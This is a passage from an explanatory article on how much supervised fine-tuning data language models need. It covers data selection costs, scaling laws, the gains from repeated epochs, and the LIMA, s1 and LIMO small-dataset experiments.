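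| BBH (reasoning) | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 36.5 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 40.2 | 45.9 |

Pandia and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than difficulty, but the table supports a weaker claim. Selecting for coverage brought small gains on knowledge and reasoning, and with 5% of the data it did worse than random selection on coding. Choosing the hardest example in each cluster instead of a random one brought no improvement.

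Variety can matter even among correct answers to the same problems. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared two kinds of training sets, one of verified solutions with similar sequences of reasoning steps and one of verified solutions with different sequences. When the models were then trained with RL, the one that had started from the more varied set solved more problems at every level of difficulty.

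Combining criteria for selecting demonstrations may work better than using one. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single method changed with the task and model size. Combinations found by an automated search beat the strongest alternative by 0.9 to 2.9 points on reasoning, and training on the full data by 1.8 to 3.7.

### When selection pays

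Selection has to justify its computing cost as well as improve the model. By the usual estimate, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to read a token and 6N to train on it. Suppose the same model scores a pool of D examples of equal length, and the developer then trains on n of them for E epochs. If random selection would need m examples to reach the same result, scoring saves computation only when

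m − n > D / (3E)

Ivison and colleagues had 5.8 million examples and trained for two epochs, so scoring the pool took as much computation as training on about 967,000 examples. Scoring it to pick only 10,000 takes nearly 100 times as much computation as training on them. They found that RDS+ became worthwhile only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. Training on 326,000 examples still took far less computation than training on the whole pool, roughly 22% including the scoring, and gave about the same score (50.9 against 50.8).

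Scoring demonstrations with a smaller model takes less computation, and Nayak and colleagues got useful selections from models with only 135 million parameters. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) found that many powerful selection methods are almost never the best use of a fixed computing budget. Methods based on loss were worthwhile only when the model being trained was about five times the size of the scoring model, and methods that compare training updates, like LESS, only when it was ten times the size. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), concludes that a computationally intensive method is justified only if enough training follows to make up for the computation spent on selection. When computation is limited, simple rules or even random sampling make better use of it.

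With small datasets, training on everything is often cheaper than selecting examples. Diddee and Ippolito estimated that training on all of Alpaca cost $15.60 in rented computing, while scoring it cost $111.15 with Cherry, $33.80 with DEITA and $12.66 with AlpaGasus. Training on 10,000 selected examples would add about $3, so even AlpaGasus would save nothing.

For a general-purpose model, a sensible starting point is to remove obvious errors and draw a random sample balanced across sources. Choosing long examples from each cluster takes little compute and is also worth testing, especially for a weaker base model. Similarity methods make more sense when the developer knows the target tasks, has representative examples of them, and is selecting from a pool that is mostly about other things. Developers should compare any method they try with several random draws. In Xia and colleagues' experiments,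 the average score varied by up to 2.4 points between random draws, which is more than many of the gains reported for selection methods.

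## Dataset size and how performance changes with it

An extra thousand examples may improve a model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the skill being taught, the model and how much data it already has. Dataset sizes are also awkward to compare, because there are several ways to measure them.

### Examples, tokens and updates

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens. The 1,030-example set mentioned earlier includes 30 additional conversations. The agent dataset from *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* has 100 times as many examples as the 1,000-example set but 6,000 times as much text, at 4.5 billion tokens.

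A third measure is the number of updates, the steps at which the software changes the model's weights. Most developers process a batch of several examples before each update, so

updates = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 epochs with batches of 32, which gives about 470 updates. The agent model's developers trained for one epoch with batches of 16. They packed shorter records together into sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, so the number of updates could be as low as about 2,100, compared with 6,250 without packing.

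| | LIMA | Agent dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1,000 | About 100,000 | 100 |
| Tokens | About 750,000 | About 4.5 billion | 6,000 |
| Updates | About 470 | About 2,100 to 6,250 | 5 to 13 |

A dataset's average record length can also hide large differences between types of record. In the agent dataset, coding and engineering records average 48,000 tokens, while instruction-following records average 3,000. A set with equal numbers of each would take 94% of its tokens from coding and engineering.

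### OpenAI's doubling rule

OpenAI requires at least 10 examples for SFT and has seen improvements with 50 to 100. It recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and, if they have no effect, rethinking the task or the prompt before adding more. These numbers are low partly because OpenAI's customers start with a model that already follows instructions, so the examples only have to teach one task. OpenAI also recommends repeating the full instructions in every example, especially with fewer than 100, because a model may need more examples if it has to learn the task from demonstrations alone.

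This advice is for OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is winding down. It plans to restrict new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

For larger datasets, OpenAI expects a similar improvement each time the number of examples doubles. It suggests training one model on all the current data and another on half of it. The performance gap between them is a rough estimate of what the next doubling would add.

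Suppose a model scores 71% after training on 400 examples and 75% after training on 800, and the developer wants to predict its score after training on 6,400, which is three more doublings. If each doubling adds 4 points, the score would be 75 + 3 × 4 = 87%. If each doubling instead cuts the error rate by the same proportion as the first, which reduced it from 29% to 25% (a factor of 0.862), the error rate would fall to 25 × 0.862³ = 16%, and the score would be about 84%.

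| Examples | Same gain per doubling | Same proportional cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 71% | 71% |
| 800 | 75% | 75% |
| 1,600 | 79% | 78% |
| 6,400 | 87% | 84% |
| 25,600 | 95% | 88% |
| 102,400 | 103% | 91% |

Both rules fit the two measurements exactly, and their predictions differ little at first. The constant-gain rule must eventually fail because it predicts scores above 100%, while the proportional rule always leaves some errors. The proportional rule is a power law in which the error rate is proportional to n^−0.214, where n is the number of examples and 0.214 is the base-2 logarithm of 29/25.

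Under either rule, each further point takes more data. With a constant gain, improving by 4 points requires 400 new examples when starting from 400, but 3,200 when starting from 3,200. With a proportional cut, the amount needed rises faster. Going from 75% to 76% takes about 170 more examples, and going from 84% to 85% takes about 2,300. One reason is that the remaining errors increasingly involve unusual requests. If a kind of request makes up one in a thousand prompts, going from 800 to 1,600 examples adds, on average, less than one example of it.

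Some errors may not be removable. If 10% of the test questions have wrong reference answers, only the other errors can shrink, from 19% to 15% in this example. Three more doublings would then raise the score to about 83%. Two training runs aren't enough to tell whether the error rate has such a floor, and a third run on 200 examples would hardly help, because the three rules predict scores between 66% and 67% at that size, which are too close to tell apart.

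The measured 4-point gap is also uncertain. With 500 test questions, its standard error is about 2.8 points, or somewhat less because both models answer the same questions. Extrapolating the gap over three doublings triples the uncertainty, so the predicted gain of 12 points could easily be 4 or 20. The choice of training examples can also move scores by a couple of points, and training on several different random halves would reduce this error.

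The half-data test has another weakness. If both runs last the same number of epochs, the model trained on half the data also gets half as many updates, so part of the performance gap may come from less training rather than fewer examples.

### A scaling law for data and model size

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, looked for one formula that covers both the amount of fine-tuning data and the size of the model. They pretrained two families of models with 1 to 16 billion parameters, one on English and German and the other on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned the models to translate, using up to 25 million examples, or to summarise articles in four languages. Their law is

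L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

where the symbols have these meanings:

- **L** is the predicted loss on test examples.
- **X** is the number of parameters in the model.
- **D** is the number of fine-tuning examples.
- **α and β** determine how quickly the loss falls as X and D grow.
- **A** is a constant that sets the scale.
- **E** is the loss that would remain however large X and D became.

Zhang and colleagues estimated A, α, β and E separately for each task and training method. Doubling the data multiplies the first part of the formula, the reducible loss, by 2^−β. If β = 0.15, doubling the data cuts the reducible loss by about 10%, and halving it would take roughly 100 times as much data. The table shows what the estimates imply when training updates all of a model's weights.

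| Task | α | β | Cut in reducible loss from doubling the model | Cut from doubling the data | Increase in data that equals doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.15 | 30% | 10% | 11 times |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 21% | 9% | 5 times |
| Summarising | 0.24 | 0.087 | 15% | 6% | 7 times |

Extra data helped less with LoRA, a method that saves memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small added matrices. Doubling the data with LoRA cut the reducible loss by about 5% for English–German and 2% for the other two tasks. The researchers suggest LoRA or a similar method when only thousands of examples are available, and full fine-tuning when there are millions. The dataset size at which full fine-tuning becomes the better choice varied so much between tasks that a value from one is of little use for another.

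Because the formula multiplies the effects of model size and data size, doubling the data removes the same share of the reducible loss at every model size. A larger model has less of this loss left, so it gains less in absolute terms. Zhang and colleagues also tried a formula that sums separate terms for model and data. The multiplicative formula predicted held-out results slightly better on average, though not on every task.

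They tested the law by fitting it to smaller models and datasets and predicting the results for larger ones. Most predictions were close, but those for the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model fine-tuned with LoRA were poor. They blame unstable pretraining of that model and having only four model sizes to fit.

The estimates of E are less reliable than the overall shape of the curve. For summarising, E is 0.98 with full fine-tuning, 0.2 with LoRA and 0.0005 with prompt tuning, which trains only a set of numbers placed before the input. E can depend on the method, but such a wide range suggests that the fit can't reliably distinguish a real floor from a very slow decline.

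A lower loss doesn't always mean better output. In most settings, automatic quality scores rose closely in step with falling loss. But for full fine-tuning on English–German translation across model sizes, the correlation between loss and quality was only −0.18, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This setting also had the largest benefit from model size in the table.

Full fine-tuning usually made the models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt, and adding fine-tuning data often weakened this ability further. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that translation and summarising are narrow tasks and that the law might not hold for open-ended ones. Their models also learned one task at a time, whereas a general assistant has to learn many.

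### Mathematics, code and conversation

In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared how three abilities changed with the amount of training data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on 110,142 solutions to school mathematics problems, 20,022 coding examples or 86,060 conversations with chatbots. They also trained on a quarter, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and a 256th of each set. The smallest sets had 430 mathematics examples, 78 coding examples and 336 conversations.

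The mathematics and code columns below give the percentage of problems solved. The conversation columns give scores on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10.

| Share of each full set | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 33B | Code, 7B | Code, 33B | Conversation, 7B | Conversation, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 12.7 | 29.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 | 4.00 | 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 5.11 | 5.99 |
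| 1/16 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 12.2 | 22.0 | 5.61 | 6.17 |
| 1/4 | 43.4 | 56.1 | 11.6 | 25.6 | 5.85 | 6.66 |
| All | 49.1 | 57.9 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 5.88 | 6.63 |

Conversation scores improved quickly and then levelled off. With 1,344 examples, both models reached roughly 90% of their score with all 86,060. Mathematics scores kept improving, although the 33B model gained only 3.3 points from the last sixteenfold increase in data. Code scores rose fairly steadily for the 33B model and irregularly for the 7B one. The coding test has only 164 problems, so the 7B model's drop between a sixteenth and a quarter of the data was just one problem.

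Both earlier extrapolation rules overestimate the mathematics scores. The 33B model's score rose from 44.6% to 54.6% when the dataset grew from 1,720 to 6,883 examples. After two more fourfold increases, the score would be 74.6% if each increase added the same number of percentage points, or 69.5% if each reduced errors by the same proportion. The measured score was 57.9%. For the 7B model, the same rules give 62.3% and 55.9%, and the measured score was 49.1%.

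Some of this flattening may come from counting each solution as a separate example. The 110,142 solutions answer only about 7,500 different questions. If each question had the same number of solutions, a random sixteenth of the set would cover about 60% of the questions, and a random quarter would cover nearly all of them. After that, almost all added examples are new solutions to questions already in the training data, so the results may understate the value of new questions.

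Models trained on the smallest sets also received very few updates. Dong and colleagues trained for three epochs, so 336 conversations gave 63 updates at the batch size of 16 reported in their main text, or about 8 at the batch size of 128 reported in their appendix. This may be why the 33B model scored lower than the 7B model with so few conversations. It may have needed more epochs rather than more data.

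Combining the three sets improved performance when data was scarce but reduced it when data was plentiful. With 1/256 of each set, mixing raised the 33B model's mathematics score from 29.2% to 36.5% and its code score from 14.0% to 17.7%. The mixture gave the model more examples and therefore more updates, which may account for part of the gain. With the full sets, mixing lowered the code score from 26.8% to 18.9% and the conversation score from 6.63 to 6.07.

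A small number of examples can also preserve an ability a model has already learned. After training on mathematics and code and then on conversations, the 7B model solved 32.6% of the mathematics problems. Adding 430 mathematics and 78 coding examples to the conversation stage raised this to 41.9% without making the model worse at conversation.

Other specialised subjects have a similar need for data. Xu and colleagues, whose keyword-based method for generating prompts was described earlier, trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 to 6,000 of their synthetic examples. Scores on all three datasets they tested were still rising at 6,000. A developer needs a separate learning curve for each important skill, because the average score could level off while one skill is still improving.

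### Fewer examples, more often

None of these experiments held the number of updates constant as the dataset grew. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) did so in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned three base models on long reasoning traces from the data for Olmo 3, using sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each contained in the next larger one. The batch size was one, so a run on 51,200 examples for one epoch and a run on 400 examples for 128 epochs both made 51,200 updates.

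Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 points higher after 128 passes through 400 examples than after one pass through 51,200. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, with 30 problems each, and the science test GPQA. The table gives average accuracy across the three tests for runs of 51,200 updates each.

| Examples | Epochs | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
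| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

A poorly chosen learning rate for the single pass is an unlikely explanation. The researchers picked each model's learning rate by testing several values in that setting, one epoch on 51,200 examples, and then used the same rate in all other settings, which if anything favoured the single pass.

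Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their answers. The researchers stopped each response after 30,000 tokens, three times the length of the longest training example. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses after one epoch, against 89% after 32. An appendix breaks down 792 responses to GPQA questions, with somewhat higher scores than in the main results:

| Examples and epochs | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
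|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 244 (31%) | 105 (13%) | 43% |
| 12,800 × 4 | 488 (62%) | 223 (28%) | 46% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 781 (99%) | 317 (40%) | 41% |

Accuracy among finished responses barely changed. The models may still differ in how well they reason, because the single-epoch model may have finished mainly the easier questions. The model trained for 16 epochs finished 537 more responses than the single-epoch model and got 212 more right, or 39% of the 537. Guessing among GPQA's four options would get 25% right, so the additional answers were better than guesses.

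It is unclear why repetition teaches a model to stop. Every run with 51,200 updates trained on the end of a response 51,200 times, so the number of endings can't be the reason. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that SFT here mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, but they leave the mechanism as an open problem.

### When to stop repeating

As with InstructGPT, validation loss kept rising while results improved, so it doesn't help in choosing the number of epochs. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using token accuracy on the training set instead. This is the share of tokens in the training completions that match the model's most probable prediction. For Olmo3-7B, it rose from 75.7% after one epoch to 92.2% after eight and 98.0% after 16, when the model had almost memorised the completions and test accuracy stopped improving.

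The signal works less well as a precise threshold. Qwen3-4B did best after eight epochs, when its token accuracy was 96.1%. At 16 epochs, token accuracy was 99.9%, but the test score had fallen by more than three points. By 128 epochs, the model had lost most of its gains from repetition. Stopping slightly before full memorisation therefore seems safer than waiting for 100% token accuracy, at least with small models.

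Olmo3-7B lost some accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after memorising a set of 200 examples through repeated training. It lost more when the same number of updates used new examples.

### The teacher and wrong answers

Kopiczko and colleagues next generated their own mathematics traces with two teachers, Qwen3-0.6B and the much stronger Qwen3-8B, and trained Olmo3-7B on each set. Repetition helped with both. Going from 400 to 1,600 examples at 16 epochs raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the stronger teacher, but only from 20.6% to 20.8% with the weaker one. With the weaker teacher, giving the student four times as many updates even lowered the share of problems it solved at least once over several attempts, from 54.0% to 49.5% at best.

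They also divided the stronger teacher's traces by whether the final answer was right. After 16 passes through 400 examples, the results were:

| Final answers in the training set | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 29.3 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| All right | 23.4 | 37.3 | 34.2 |

The researchers suggest that the wrong answers came from harder problems, and that training on these helped even without a correct solution. The traces may also have contained many sound steps, as Hou and colleagues found in their own data. A model that mainly needs to learn how to work through and finish a long argument could learn that from either set. The differences are too small to show that wrong answers are better, since each AIME has only 30 problems and the reported settings list only one random seed. The result also doesn't extend to factual questions, where a wrong date has no useful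 reasoning around it.

### Why new examples still matter

The experiment compares new examples with repeated ones when the number of updates is fixed. It doesn't compare a small dataset with a large one when the developer can train on both for many epochs. The largest set, 51,200 examples, was used for only one epoch, and 16 epochs would have taken 819,200 updates. The results with the stronger teacher suggest that more examples would help if the number of epochs stayed the same, although those runs also had more updates.

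Even when the number of training updates was held fixed, the smallest sets were often not the best. Qwen3-8B scored 37.6% with 3,200 examples and 30.4% with 400. Qwen3-4B scored almost 17 points higher with 6,400 examples than with 400. Once the models had nearly memorised the data, more variety helped more than further repetition. Hou and colleagues similarly found that three passes through a smaller set did worse than one pass through a larger and more varied one.

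The tests also covered only mathematics and science questions that require long reasoning. Repeating 400 traces can't teach a model a programming library, a language or a company procedure that appears in neither the traces nor its pretraining data. Developers of large models already combine many examples with some repetition. Olmo 3's developers made two passes through more than two million examples, and DeepSeek trained R1 for two to three epochs.

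A developer deciding whether to buy more demonstrations can therefore improve on the half-data test by training on both the full set and the half for enough epochs that token accuracy approaches 100%, and recording test scores along the way. If the best model from the full set still clearly beats the best model from the half, more data will probably help. If the two are about equal, the money may be better spent on different kinds of examples or a stronger teacher.

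## The argument that a thousand examples are enough

Scores often level off as a dataset grows, and several passes through a small set can beat one pass through a large one. Some researchers go further and argue that a capable base model needs only about a thousand well-chosen demonstrations. The best-known version of this idea is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 and built LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") to test.

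### The argument in four steps

"Alignment" here means teaching a model to respond in the way users want. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. Fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people.
3. A model can learn a format from few examples.
4. A small set of demonstrations is therefore enough.

Suppose a base model was trained on many pages that name Canberra as the capital of Australia. Given a question about the capital, it might still continue with more quiz questions instead of an answer. A thousand demonstrations about cooking, grammar and geometry could teach it to answer directly. It would then reply "Canberra", even if none of the demonstrations mentioned Australia.

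Whether a small set is enough depends on the goal. The argument easily supports using a small set to give a model a helpful manner. If the developer wants the highest possible accuracy in mathematics, the argument also has to assume that a model uses its abilities fully as soon as it answers in the right format. A base model may have seen every method in a textbook and still choose the wrong one half the time. Training on more examples might make it choose better without teaching it any new methods.

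### What went into LIMA

| Source | Examples | Average completion, in tokens | Share of completion text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 | 10% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |

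In the introduction to their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe 250 examples as written by hand. But according to their table of sources, they wrote 200 of these and took the other 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, one from each of 50 tasks, editing some to match their style. The remaining 750 came from community websites. Long wikiHow articles supplied over half of the text the model learned to produce.

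The thousand examples came from a long selection process with strict filters. The researchers took top-voted Stack Exchange answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any that used the first person or referred to other answers, which removed much of what makes forum replies poor demonstrations. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because jokes often get the most votes there. They wrote their own answers in a consistent tone, and many of these begin by acknowledging the question.

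### The comparison with GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set to produce LIMA, which they tested on 300 prompts. A second group within the team wrote 230 of the prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Crowd workers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one or called a tie. They rated LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. LIMA also tended to beat the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

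The 43% includes ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57%. Two equally good models would each score above 50% on this measure, because a tie counts for both. The other models were the versions available in April 2023. The researchers admit that the people who wrote the training prompts had considerable contact with those who wrote the test prompts, so the test prompts may resemble the training prompts more than real users' requests would.

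The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. Half were excellent, and only six failed to do what the prompt asked. Most of the prompts resembled a training example in format, but on 20 prompts that didn't, 45% of the responses were still excellent and 20% failed. One of these prompts asked for a stand-up routine mocking a power company, and LIMA wrote one, though its training set contained nothing similar. It must have learned about comedy and electricity bills in pretraining. Results like this are good evidence for the first step of the argument, but they can't show how much better the same model would have been with more demonstrations.

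### Variety, quality and quantity

To answer that question, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller 7-billion-parameter models on different datasets and had ChatGPT rate the helpfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 6.

- **Variety:** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples gave clearly better results than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. The researchers acknowledge that the sources differ in other ways too. wikiHow's answers are over three times as long, for instance.
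- **Quality:** the filtered Stack Exchange set scored 0.5 points higher than an unfiltered one of the same size. Some filters concerned style, so this result doesn't separate better content from a more suitable manner.
- **Quantity:** enlarging the Stack Exchange set up to sixteenfold brought no improvement.

The quantity test is the most direct evidence that a small set is enough, but the added examples came from one source and the test measured only general helpfulness. Dong and colleagues also found that conversation scores leveled off as the amount of data grew, but mathematics scores kept rising.

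Adding a few examples sometimes made a large difference. LIMA's first thousand examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model stopped following the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. The researchers added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. In preliminary work, adding six examples with formatting requirements was enough for the model to produce a structured marketing plan, though the training set contained no such plans.

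These cases are consistent with the claim that a model needs few examples to learn a format. They also show that a set of a thousand examples can omit a format entirely, and developers may not notice until they test for it.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Writing and choosing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up. LIMA is also less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky random sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak response.

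### Format first, accuracy later

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the argument on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and "multihop" questions, which take several steps of reasoning. The accuracy P rose roughly as a power law in the number of examples D:

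P = a × D^(1/b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the task. Doubling the data multiplies the accuracy by 2^(1/b). These are the values that the fitted curves give for Llama 3 8B:

| Task | Gain from each doubling | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.5% | 36 | 48 | 62 (7,500 examples) |
| Multihop questions | 9.3% | 21 | 28 | 32 (2,700) |
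| Precise instructions, Conifer data | 6.0% | 46 | 56 | 64 (5,000) |
| Precise instructions, Dolly data | 3.3% | 38 | 43 | 49 (15,000) |
| Coding | 3.0% | 33 | 36 | 40 (10,000) |

The gains are relative, so a 9.5% gain on a score of 48 is about 4.6 points. Stopping at 1,000 examples would mean scoring about 14 points lower in mathematics but only four lower in coding, where a developer might reasonably stop there.

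The curves are approximate. At 1,000 examples, the multihop curve gives a score of 28, but the measured score was 36, on a test of only 100 questions. The mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. The demonstrations break each problem into smaller questions, answer them in turn, then give the final answer. Most of the improvement in following this format came within the first 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling after that.

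This agrees with the argument about format but contradicts the conclusion that a small set is enough. The researchers add that total mistakes correlate more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 in mathematics) than with formatting errors (0.93), but each figure is based on only four models and the difference is small.

All three researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if developers decide they need more of it. Their main datasets and models are public, so others can repeat the experiments, and Dong and colleagues' results support the same conclusion.

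### A judge that preferred wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues next trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of each task. They then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers using the comparison prompt from the LIMA paper.

| | Accuracy with LIMA | Accuracy with task examples | Judge preferred LIMA | Judge preferred task examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
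| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multihop questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong more often. If the judge saw the same answers that were scored for accuracy, it preferred a wrong LIMA answer on at least 69.7% of the questions (84.4 − 14.7), including at least 16% where the other model's answer was correct. The judge was asked which answer was better but wasn't given a solution, and LIMA's fuller, more conversational answers probably looked more helpful than a bare chain of sub-questions.

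The multihop result is a counterexample, because the judge preferred the more accurate model. Model judges can therefore identify the more accurate model, but their preferences aren't a substitute for checking the answers. This experiment doesn't overturn the 43%, because LIMA's evaluation used people as well as GPT-4, and many of its prompts had no single correct answer.

The accuracy figures are a somewhat unfair test of LIMA, which contains hardly any arithmetic, but they are evidence that a general set of a thousand examples is not enough for every task.

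### Can fine-tuning add knowledge?

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the argument's first step, in which models learn knowledge "entirely" in pretraining, where Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely". They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is.

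They taught the events either through SFT on the direct questions or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. They tried this with both the base model and a version that they had already fine-tuned on older multihop questions. The table gives the percentage of multihop questions answered correctly.

| | Before | After SFT on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
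| Model with multihop practice | 27 | 55 | 71 |

SFT did add usable facts, so the strict version of the argument is false. The researchers conclude that practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but their SFT results support this only weakly. The model that had practised reasoning started 15 points ahead and gained 28 points, while the base model gained 25. The difference is much clearer when the event is in the prompt, at 44 points against 22. Both models still made up details about the events.

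### A thousand reasoning traces

LIMA was mostly about conversation, where a small set of examples is most likely to be enough. In early 2025, two groups claimed that a small set was also enough for competition mathematics.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. From the 24,496 that remained, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question in it, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples from 50 subjects. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

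The table compares the result with other 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

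s1 reached 56.7 on AIME with a technique called budget forcing. When the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes corrects itself. The improvement from this technique came from extra computation during the test.

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples. It scored 53.3 on AIME, while the model trained on the selected thousand scored 50.0, a difference of one problem out of 30. The researchers conclude that the extra data offers no substantial gain, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit.

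Training on the thousand examples took 7 processor-hours instead of 394. But selecting them required traces for the whole pool, so using fewer examples reduced only the training time. A model trained on a random thousand scored 36.7 on AIME. Careful selection may have mattered more here than in most of the earlier comparisons with random sampling, though AIME is a small test.

Here too, training worked even though many of the answers were wrong. The researchers' grader accepted only 53.6% of the traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that a later version, s1.1, kept the approach but used traces by DeepSeek-R1. Of those traces, 63.0% were correct.

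### What the model already knew

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used even fewer examples. They filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817 that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. People and models supplied solutions, and the researchers kept those that were correct, clearly organised and contained many checks. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on their set and on two much larger ones, and compared the results.

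| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 72.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model scores 16.5 on AIME here and 26.7 in the s1 paper, so a ten-point gap between two papers may come from differences in testing alone.

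The larger sets differ from LIMO in more than size. NuminaMath has much shorter solutions, and training on it made the model worse. OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison because it contains long traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenThoughts* that they built it by expanding Bespoke's 17,000 examples. Yet Bespoke-32B scored 93.0 on MATH500 in the s1 paper, while the model trained on the expanded set scored only 80.6 in Ye and colleagues' test. That model also did worse on elementary mathematics than the model before fine-tuning. There may have been a problem in the training or scoring, such as unfinished answers, so this comparison is poor evidence that more examples are harmful.

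Ye and colleagues explain their result with a version of the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They argue that a few demonstrations can bring out complex reasoning if the model has already learned the subject and has room to write out long solutions. To test whether prior knowledge matters, they trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same examples. This older model has the same size and design as the newer one, but its pretraining included less mathematical data, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%.

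That result fits their explanation, but the two models also went through different fine-tuning before the experiment. Both s1 and LIMO started from a model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Their 1,000 and 817 examples were therefore added after earlier fine-tuning, whereas LIMA's thousand came straight after pretraining.

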